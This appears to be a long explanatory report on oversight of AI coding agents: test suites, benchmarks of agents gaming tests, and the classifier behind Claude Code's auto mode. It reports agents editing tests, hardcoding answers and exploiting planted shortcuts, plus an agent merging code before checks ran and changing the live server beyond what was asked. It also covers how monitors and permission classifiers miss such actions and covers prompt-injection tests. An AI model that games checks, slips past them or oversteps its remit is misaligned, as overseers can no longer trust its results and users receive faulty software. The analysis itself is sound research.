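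Ronacher also worries that teams will come to depend on AI models to maintain code that no person understands. Those teams would be in trouble if the price rose or they lost access. Still, he doubts that programmers can avoid such loops. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, already receive more security reports than they can easily handle, most of them written with AI. They may need agents of their own to sort through the reports.

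*Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026) proposes that agents investigate, write and test, while engineers decide what to release and answer for the consequences. Before a change reaches users, somebody must be able to explain why it is safe. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) adds that a loop can run with nobody reading the code only if the check is cheap to run, frequent and hard to fake. A nightly job that fixes one kind of minor flaw and proposes a small change would qualify, but login systems and billing would not, because mistakes there could do too much damage. By this standard, a product that controls access to company systems is a poor choice for a factory without human review.

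Osmani suggests that people read a plan of about 200 lines before the agent starts, instead of 2,000 lines of code afterwards. At that ratio, an OpenAI engineer's daily 2,300 lines of code would become 230 lines of plans, which would take about 35 minutes to read. The engineer could stop a bad design early, but would still need tests to check whether the code followed the plan.

### Defects, security and maintenance so far

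McCarthy gives no defect rate, security record or maintenance cost for the factory, so outsiders have little to judge it by. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) announced in March 2026 that another security company had bought StrongDM. The sale is not evidence about the code, and a team member wrote that the companies had agreed to it before the team published its method.

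The team released the code for one program, CXDB, which stores records of agents' work and has about 32,000 lines. A developer in the Hacker News discussion spent a few minutes looking at a few of its files and found places where the program silently ignored errors, and others where its behavior depended on searching the wording of its own error messages. The developer couldn't say for certain that any of these was a bug. A team member thanked them, promised to set agents to work on the problems, and added that human experts can still generally beat the models.

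The best-documented failure comes from HumanLayer, which makes tools for programming with agents. Horthy (2026) writes in *Harness Engineering is not Enough* that the company stopped reading its code in July 2025. Eventually its site went down with a fault that the agents couldn't fix, and its engineers had to search through code they hadn't looked at for three months. Osmani reports that the experiment lasted about four months.

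Horthy blames the way companies train coding models. In a typical exercise, a model gets a reward if its change fixes a problem and the old tests still pass. It gets no penalty for a design that will cause trouble six months later, because the exercise is over by then. He acknowledges that he can't prove models are bad at maintenance, since no good benchmark measures it. HumanLayer's customers are teams that keep people involved, so he also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. And the trial would have ended around November 2025, when, by Willison's account, new models made coding agents significantly more reliable. Horthy answers that newer models are much better at one-off problems but hardly any better at maintaining a large program.

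Faros, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, has broader figures covering 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Horthy cited them in his talk, and the conference's organiser, AI Engineer (2026), published them with his slides. Heavy use of AI went with 54% more bugs per developer and 243% more incidents, such as outages, per pull request. The bug figure is hard to interpret because developers who write more code would produce more bugs even if its quality stayed the same. The incident figure is more worrying, unless pull requests also became larger. But most of these teams weren't running factories without human review, and the comparison doesn't establish that AI caused the difference.

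There is better evidence that people understand less of what they delegate. Osmani cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who had used AI to write code scored 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. In a factory like StrongDM's, where people don't read the code, the gap would presumably be wider. This lack of understanding matters most during an outage the agents can't fix, as HumanLayer found.

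Customers know even less. If a buyer asked how StrongDM made its product, the company could honestly answer that agents wrote it, tested it on copies of the buyer's services and reached a certain satisfaction score. Stanford Law School's article points out that no industry standard sets a passing score, and that the usual contracts disclaim responsibility for defects, as they did when people reviewed the code. A company confident in its software factory could offer a warranty based on its scores or the accuracy of its copies, but the article reports that none has yet.

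## A test suite that missed the main feature

In early 2026, Christopher Meiklejohn used Claude Code to build a social app for music fans in a week, and his friends began to use it. Users search for an album, write about it and submit the post, which then appears in a feed. Three weeks later, he reported in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) that Claude had written 154 tests for the site, none of which created a post.

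They were end-to-end tests, scripts that operate a site through a browser much as a user would. Such tests can replace a person who clicks through the site after every change to see what still works. Meiklejohn had asked for them several times.

### What the tests covered

Claude wrote 33 tests for a feature called tour crews, 28 for shows and 25 for song battles. The posts test file had 11 tests, but they only confirmed that pages appeared. One confirmed that the new-post page had a search form, but no test used the form to search for an album.

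Some other tests needed a post to exist, for example so that they could "like" it. They created the post with a helper function that sent it straight to the server and skipped the form. The tests for liking would therefore probably have failed if the server had stopped accepting posts, but all 154 tests would still have passed if the submit button had stopped working.

The project's instructions included a rule in bold: "Write a new test for every new user-facing behavior." Claude added this rule on 23 February and then wrote 113 more tests, none of them for posting. Meiklejohn sees the missing test as a failure to follow instructions, but the rule as worded covered only new behaviors, and posting was part of the original app.

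He also offers a simpler explanation: Claude tests whatever it has just built, and no later session was about posting. That fits the record, which contains no sign that Claude avoided the test. The same thing can happen on a project with a single purpose. *Claudony*, a system in which one instance of Claude manages others through conversation, had 64 passing tests before anyone tried that conversation with a real Claude.

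The gap became a problem when Meiklejohn noticed that anyone could call more than 25 of the server's functions without logging in. The fix changed 57 lines on the server and 56 in the site's pages, and it broke several things. The existing tests caught some of them but didn't check whether people could still submit a post.

### Merged before the checks began

GitHub can run a project's tests on each pull request and block the merge if they fail. But the checks take a few seconds to register, and on Meiklejohn's project the merge button was green until they did. Claude repeatedly opened a pull request and merged it within those seconds. Meiklejohn found out when he saw merged pull requests that had passed no checks. Some of the checks failed after the code was already in the main version.

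Meiklejohn writes that Claude worked out how to get around the checks. His account gives the order of events but none of Claude's reasoning, and an agent that always merges as soon as it can would have done the same without looking for a way around them. Either way, the fix is to set GitHub to require a passing result before a merge, instead of blocking only after a failing one.

Test results that arrive after a new version goes live can still help with repairs, but they come too late to keep a fault from reaching users. Suppose the tests take eight minutes and fixing a fault takes another 20. Waiting for the tests before merging keeps the fault off the live site. If the merge comes first and the new version goes live at once, users have a broken site for 28 minutes, or all night if nobody is watching for the failure.

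### The coverage report

Meiklejohn no longer trusted the tests, so he asked Claude to measure their coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. He told Claude to build the server in a mode that records which functions run, then run the browser tests and produce a report. Claude's tool worked. It reported 42% coverage for the request handlers, the functions that each answer one kind of request, and listed 263 functions that never ran during the tests.

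Tests can't catch a fault in a function they never run, but they can also run a function without checking that it did the right thing. The helper had been sending posts to the server, so the coverage report presumably counted the posting handler as covered. The report also measured only the server, which left out the form and the submit button. Coverage could therefore have reached 100% without any test of the site's main feature.

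The tool also needed a way to make the running server save its measurements. Meiklejohn had asked only for a measurement, and a separate script would have been enough, but Claude added the feature to the live server's code. The library Claude used crashes any program built without the measuring mode. The live server was built without it, so the site went down as soon as the new version started. Once Meiklejohn understood the cause, he removed three lines in under a minute, then had to wait for his hosting company to install the fix. Starting the ordinary version once before releasing it would have exposed the crash.

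The tests checked whether a page appeared instead of whether a post went through, and some results arrived too late to stop a merge. Passing tests can also mislead when a mock accepts whatever the program does. Meiklejohn doesn't attribute any of the problems to a mock, but agents often use mocks in the tests they write.

### A mock that always approves

Suppose an online shop sends each card payment to a payment company. In the shop's test, a mock stands in for the company and returns "approved" for every request. The test buys a £45 lamp and passes if the shop marks the order as paid.

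| The shop's program | Test with the mock | With the real payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | Passes | The customer pays £45 |
| Ignores the answer and marks every order as paid | Passes | People whose cards the company declined get free lamps |
| Sends the price in pounds when the company expects pence | Passes | The customer pays 45p |

A second test, with a mock that answers "declined", would catch the program that ignores the answer, but not the mistake about pence, because the mock doesn't check the price. Many payment companies offer a test mode that accepts pretend cards. Making one purchase there and checking the amount would reveal the 45p.

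Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and they let the tests run without a real lamp. But Hora and Robbes (2026) warn in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that a mock can stop matching the real service. This could happen to StrongDM's copy of Slack.

Hora and Robbes looked at about 1.25 million commits (saved changes to a program) that programmers and agents made in 2025, across 2,168 projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Some of this difference may arise because agents work on different kinds of project, and the difference was smaller within the same project. In projects where agents had made fewer than 50 commits, the typical figures were 27% for agents and 24% for others, a difference Hora and Robbes call negligible. Where agents had made more, the figures were 36% and 28%, a small effect.

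The study doesn't establish that agents use too many mocks, because it found them by searching for names that contain words such as "mock" and "fake" and didn't check whether each one was necessary. The comparison group may also include agents' work that carried no signature. The data are from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Instructions seem to help. The browser-use project has a rule that agents must never mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five commits there in which agents added mocks, and two of those appeared to break the rule.

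### A separate evaluator

A person who read Meiklejohn's tests might have noticed that none of them covered posting, but it is less clear whether an agent would have. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic reported in March 2026 that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. He therefore had a separate agent judge the work. This evaluator clicked through the finished program and sent a list of faults back to the agent that wrote it.

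In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 worked alone on a program for making simple video games. The program looked right, but when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, the characters didn't respond to the controls. A run with an evaluator and a planning agent cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game he could play. This comparison includes only one run of each kind, and some of the improvement may have come from the planning agent.

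The evaluator was lenient at first. It would describe a real fault, dismiss it as minor and approve the work, and it seldom tried unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs, picked out the judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. He repeated this for several rounds before he found its grading reasonable. The evaluator worked because a person had compared its judgements with his own. Even then, it missed faults in parts of the program that it hadn't explored thoroughly.

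Before each stage of that work, the two agents agreed on a list of behaviours to test, with 27 items for the game's level editor alone. A similar list for Meiklejohn's site would probably include posting if the agents wrote it from a description of the site's purpose rather than from the latest change.

Rajasekaran later repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6 and a music program. The evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Because the evaluator couldn't hear, it was less help with the music itself. Anthropic advises using an evaluator only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. Newer models have since replaced both models Rajasekaran used, so the range of tasks that need an evaluator has probably changed.

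### Tests that agents exploit

NIST, the US standards agency, writes that tests of AI models must capture what the tester intended and resist gaming by the model. Meiklejohn's tests fell short of the first requirement. Several groups have measured how often agents game faulty tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to answer that 7 isn't prime. It tells models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model can pass only by cheating.

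On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% when the researchers changed one expected answer, and 54% when they added a test that contradicted another. On short programming puzzles with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote an object that registered as equal to any text, or a function that tracked how many times the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly.

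Those models date from 2025. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from a similar set of impossible problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20% when its instructions warned against cheating. Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

The problem persists in more recent models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard setup. METR also estimated the length of task the model could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable.

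The latest measurement comes from *BAITBENCH* (August 2026), which planted shortcuts in data-analysis tasks. Seven leading agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs, often after recognising that the result was invalid. The tasks were designed to invite cheating, so this rate doesn't measure how often an agent will cheat on ordinary work.

Most misleading test passes may not involve cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, write 30 large programs. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, but hidden tests checked the same features in combination. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written the features as separate pieces that couldn't share information.

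Deliberate exploits were rare. In one, Codex was asked to write a compiler but instead produced a 2,900-line table of the right answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program chose between versions using only their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

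### Locking and hiding the tests

Zhong and colleagues found that stopping agents from editing the tests worked well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly in that way. But a model can still write code that recognises a particular test and returns the output needed to pass it.

Hiding the tests, as StrongDM did with its scenarios, cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Hidden tests can also leak. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed a task's hidden tests when it ran. So the tests have to be out of reach of both the agent and its program. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the agent works with a scorer it can read, and a separate evaluator in an isolated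 environment recalculates the result from data the agent never gets.

More thorough visible tests don't always remove the need for hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores for the database fell from 35 percentage points to 9. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands at once. Extra tests help when the agent can do the work but the original tests didn't show that it was required.

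Instructions have also had mixed results. On one set of puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain any faulty test. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt about the validity of results lowered cheating by only 6.2 percentage points. A badly worded instruction may even cause cheating. In *that time it tried to delete all my tests*, Jesse (2026) recalls telling an agent that a single failing test was akin to the failure of the project. The agent tried to delete the tests, which would have left none to fail. Jesse then added a line stating that reduced coverage was the only thing worse than a failing test, and the problem never came back, though this is one developer's account from memory.

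Letting the agent ask for help worked better for some models than for others. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 a way to stop and flag a task for a human, its cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Someone then has to answer the flag, which brings back some of the waiting that the tests had removed. But a contradictory test needs a person's judgement anyway, because only the person who set the task knows which answer they wanted.

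Using another AI model to look for cheating avoids that wait but misses a lot of it. Two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. In one case, the cheating model justified a wrong answer by citing compatibility with older versions, and the monitor accepted the excuse.

None of these defences would have helped Meiklejohn much, because even with all 154 tests locked, he would have had no test for posting.

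### Planting faults

A better way to find a missing test is to break the program on purpose, which is called mutation testing. The programmer makes one small change that should cause a failure, runs the tests, and restores the program. If every test passes, the tests can't detect that fault. Mutation testing inspired the altered tests in ImpossibleBench.

Meiklejohn could have found the gap within one run by making the submit button do nothing, because all 154 tests would still have passed. In the lamp shop, a programmer could make the program ignore the payment company's answer. The test would still pass, which would show that it needs a mock that sometimes declines payments. Planting a fault also shows whether a line of code affects a test's result, which coverage can't do because it only records that the line ran.

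If the tests take five minutes to run, trying 200 planted faults takes almost 17 hours, but trying one in each of the ten most important features takes 50 minutes. Somebody has to decide which features those are, and an agent that has just built song battles may not choose posting. Some planted changes are also harmless, so tests that still pass aren't always weak.

Agents can do part of this work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a system that uses coding agents to look for ways to cheat on tests of AI agents. It found 219 flaws in ten widely used, expert-designed sets of tests, and on most of them it achieved nearly perfect scores without completing any tasks. But a search for ways to cheat may not reveal that a feature was never tested.

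MacIver (2026) puts more of the effort into reading. He lets Claude write some code that he doesn't fully understand, then lists the ways it could fail and makes sure each has a test. He reviews the tests at least as thoroughly as the code, and requires 100% coverage. The list of possible failures is more valuable than the coverage requirement, because coverage alone can mean little, as the helper function in Meiklejohn's project shows.

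### Trying the main feature once

The easiest remedy for Meiklejohn was to search for an album, write a sentence, press the button and look at the feed, which takes about a minute and needs no test code. Rajasekaran found the broken controls in his video game the same way, by trying to play it.

A single attempt shows only that posting worked that time, on that device. Meiklejohn's project had 833 commits, and checking by hand for a minute after each one would have taken nearly 14 hours. It makes more sense to try the feature by hand once, have the agent turn those steps into a test, and require the test to pass before every merge. The owner should then break the button once to confirm that the test fails.

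Some faults don't show up during normal use of the site. When the server accepted requests from anyone, a logged-in user could have posted without noticing anything wrong. To catch that fault, somebody had to log out, try to post, and check whether the server rejected the post.

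## Claude Code: a classifier in place of permission prompts

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before it ran most commands or changed a file. In 2026 the company gave most of these decisions to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. Anthropic calls this auto mode. Auto mode replaces a person's permission, whereas an emulator or a test replaces their observation or judgement. Anthropic developed it and chose to make it the default, and nothing in the company's accounts of auto mode suggests that an agent requested it.

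The prompts hadn't been working well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the acceptance rate was 97%. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe.

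But many users had stopped reviewing commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Almost half of the users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules let the agent run any Python program.

A few users were building their own substitutes for permission prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews for Anthropic, describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. He had started writing a program that used a small AI model to check each proposed action, approving the routine 90% and sending anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out.

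### How the classifier decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files. It also lets the agent edit files in the project's folder, because the user can review those edits later. Claude Code follows the user's own permission rules too, although auto mode suspends very broad ones. The classifier checks most of what remains, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project.

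In the preview version, the classifier worked in two stages. It first decided quickly whether to block an action, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it decided to block, it reviewed the action again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
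|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic chose both stages, accepting more missed actions in return for far fewer wrongful blocks. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't get a bad action approved. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier's input sometimes doesn't show where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, which the user never mentioned, it may have looked up the ID or invented it.

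Permission is harder to automate than a safety check because it depends on what the user wants, which the classifier has to infer from a few messages. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, somebody who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" may not want it to overwrite the history of the changes.

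*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested the preview version on requests that were deliberately vague about which things the agent could change or how much risk it could take. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that it should have blocked. More than a third of all the actions in the test were edits to project files, which the classifier did not check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Most requests are presumably clearer than these, but the test shows how much auto mode relies on users saying what they want.

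### When Claude Code asks again

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

The limit matters because an agent that keeps trying may eventually find a dangerous action the classifier allows. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%, for three attempts and about 90% for 20. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since the classifier tends to classify similar actions the same way, but an early limit still helps.

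An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. In the preview, such a run ended when it reached the limit. Anthropic's current documentation says instead that if a run has no way to prompt anyone, the blocked action doesn't happen but the agent keeps working. The user has to find out about the blocks afterwards.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier should block attempts to send code to a shared server, even ones it would normally allow. However, Claude Code shortens the record of a long session to save space, and the message containing the limit can disappear. Anthropic therefore recommends putting a deny rule in the settings for any limit that must hold. The thermostat's owner, for instance, should add a rule against installing on the real device before leaving the agent alone overnight.

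Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so it can reduce how often people give their judgement as well as their permission. For example, an owner who would have been asked to choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit may now learn which one the agent chose from the finished thermostat.

### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode to its Team customers as a research preview on 24 March 2026 (*Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*). At the time, it still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual plans and on Team plans. According to the current documentation, auto mode is now the default for new terminal and VS Code editor sessions on every plan. In late October, Anthropic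 began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps for the individual and Team plans.

For users who never change the settings, Anthropic has now chosen to let a classifier approve the agent's actions, and Claude Code shows them a notice about this the first time. They can return to manual approval by pressing two keys. People who had already chosen another default keep it unless they agree to switch, and organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law start in manual mode.

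### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic supported the August change with a study of 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text had changed.

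The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they blocked.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, they would have blocked 943 (89.6%). The classifier alone blocked 89.0%, so the person added about half a percentage point in this test.

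The testers also did worse on the 116 commands that the classifier missed, catching only about 5% of them compared with 13.6% of the commands overall. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. Some of the commands may have been hard for both to recognise.

Keeping the person in the loop would have taken a lot of attention. If each tester had answered 50 prompts, the six extra blocks would have required more than 52,000 answers, or nearly 9,000 per block. In the off-switch game, asking a person is worthwhile only if their answer helps enough to justify the delay, so at this rate each block would have to prevent a very serious mistake.

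The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could also be partly because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the later results. Choosing at random when each dangerous command appeared would rule out this second explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers did so.

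Fatigue can't be the main reason the testers did poorly, though, because they missed about five commands in six even early in a session. They may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared about a project that wasn't theirs. People who could lose their own files would have a better reason to read the prompt.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about such commands. Anthropic calls them "professional testers", but refers to them as developers in the caption of its chart, according to Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this study, which matters because someone who blocked everything would have scored 100%.

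The study's largest limitation is that its commands were clearly dangerous. A classifier should be good at recognising these, because it can identify many of them without knowing much about the user. The study didn't test whether the person could have cleared up an ambiguous request, which the classifier handled worst in the work by Ji and colleagues. The half a percentage point is therefore a fair estimate of how much an inattentive person adds to a danger check, but it doesn't measure how much a user adds by knowing what they want.

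### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged for review by its safety system and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting records from a company's live database. The model graded 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those in auto mode, as having serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

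Unlike the tester study, these sessions involved real projects, but the way they were selected makes the figures hard to interpret. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each cause serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63, then 6.3% of the flagged sessions caused serious harm. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate is 2.4%. Manual approval would look more than twice as dangerous even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

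The people using each mode may also have been doing different work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live systems. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake can cause serious harm, and this will account for some of the difference between the modes.

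Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it gains if customers let the agent do more. It reports that business-plan customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. These figures may be correct, but they give the company a reason to prefer a favourable comparison.

### Outside tests and hidden instructions

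Anthropic paid two outside organisations to test auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks and shared some of those that worked. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and others that Apollo had withheld.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. It ran 72 attacks ten times each against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the classifier probably contributed little to this result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the checks switched off. If that average covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

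The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on what it has to catch.

| Test | Actions or attacks missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: invented attempts to send data out, preview version | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research: invented attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% |
| Anthropic: real actions beyond the user's request, preview version | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests, preview version | 81% |

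Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that an 11% miss rate still lets dangerous actions through. He also wants more independent confirmation. He is most worried about prompt injection. He imagines a project whose instructions tell the agent to download some files with a particular tool before running the tests. The request looks routine, but the tool steals the user's data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this, and would rather stop the agent from reaching data that it could leak.

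A check that reads only the command can't detect harm hidden in the program the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed this in experiments with several such systems. A person who reads only the command can't detect the harm either.

### A permission game

The developer Alex Wauters made a browser game in which the player approves or blocks a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports the results of more than 40,000 runs. Mean accuracy was 66.3%, so the average player missed about a third of the threats.

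Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the computer, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored passwords. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script would send data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players approved the command, apparently without reading the two extra lines.

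The players did far better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew to look for them. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring, and each saw only one planted command. People seem able to recognise many dangerous commands when they expect them, but they seldom expect them in ordinary work.

The game is less informative about long sessions, since a run averaged only about ten decisions. Misses did become more common towards the end, but Wauters notes that players may have rushed as time ran out.

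Players also blocked many safe commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent delete old build files, a routine step before rebuilding a program. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

False alarms matter more when threats are rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a person catches two-thirds of the dangerous ones but also blocks a fifth of the safe ones. Only about one block in 300 would be correct, and the person would probably learn to approve everything. A classifier that caught 89% of the dangerous commands and blocked 0.4% of the safe ones would be right about once in every five or six blocks. These rates come from different tests, so this is only an illustration.

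### Why people reject plans

Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that what people are asked affects how carefully they respond.

A plan is easier for the user to judge than a command. The thermostat's owner may not know what a long shell command does, but can object to a plan that removes the frost warning. There are also fewer plans to read. In ten minutes, the owner could give 50 prompts 12 seconds each, or two plans five minutes each.

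The 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. Many rejections may be ordinary disagreements about the work, and asking for a different plan is easy before the agent has started. The average plan may also have more wrong with it than the average command. Anthropic could test whether people notice danger in plans by repeating the tester study with one harmful step hidden in a plan.

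Still, the difference fits the decisions people already prefer to make themselves. In the sessions Anthropic studied in June, users made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the details to Claude. They also keep control of some individual actions, such as sending messages, which may be safe to send but not say what the sender wants. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on his colleagues' code before they go out, and an engineer at the health company Garner set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

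Approving a plan can't replace every later check. A user may approve "run the database migration" without knowing that the migration script also deletes a table, so a classifier or a restricted environment is still useful when the agent carries out the plan.

### Do experienced users keep watching?

Experienced users of Claude Code approved more actions automatically than less experienced users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic took the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring, but the technology news site The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

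One difficulty is that turns vary in length. In Anthropic's later study, a novice's prompt led to about five actions by Claude, and an expert's to about 12. If new and experienced users had turns of those lengths, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. Experienced users would interrupt a larger share of their turns but let more actions pass between interruptions. The comparison is rough because the study rated people's expertise in the task, not their experience with Claude Code.

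Users interrupted the agent to add technical information or correct it in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. They were mostly contributing knowledge and judgement that they might never have given in response to a permission prompt.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built with its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, but an agent can also go wrong in more ways.

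The approval and interruption figures predate auto mode. The experienced users had chosen to approve actions automatically, often after hundreds of sessions in which they learned what Claude tends to get wrong. A new user now gets similar freedom from the first session. Nobody can tell from those figures whether new users will learn to interrupt at the right moments.

### The case for supporting the overseer

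Automation may also make people worse at supervising it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the attention, judgement and technical skill that oversight requires. They want developers to give these human needs as much weight as the agent's abilities.

Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets. The operator then has to take over in the rare cases that the machine can't handle, which are often the hardest.

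Auto mode has a version of this problem. After the classifier repeatedly blocks actions, Claude Code prompts a user who may not have looked at a command for hours. The user then has to work out what the agent has been doing and why the classifier blocked it. But users may give a rare prompt more attention than the fiftieth in a row. Anthropic hasn't reported how well people answer these prompts, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

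Tiredness and loss of skill also develop over different timescales. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study happened within a session, and a break might reverse it. Someone who has hardly read a command in a year may need to relearn the skill. Auto mode could therefore reduce tiredness but worsen the loss of skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about training, where companies can use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired people approve whatever looks confident and easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing that, which would make mistakes even harder for people to notice.

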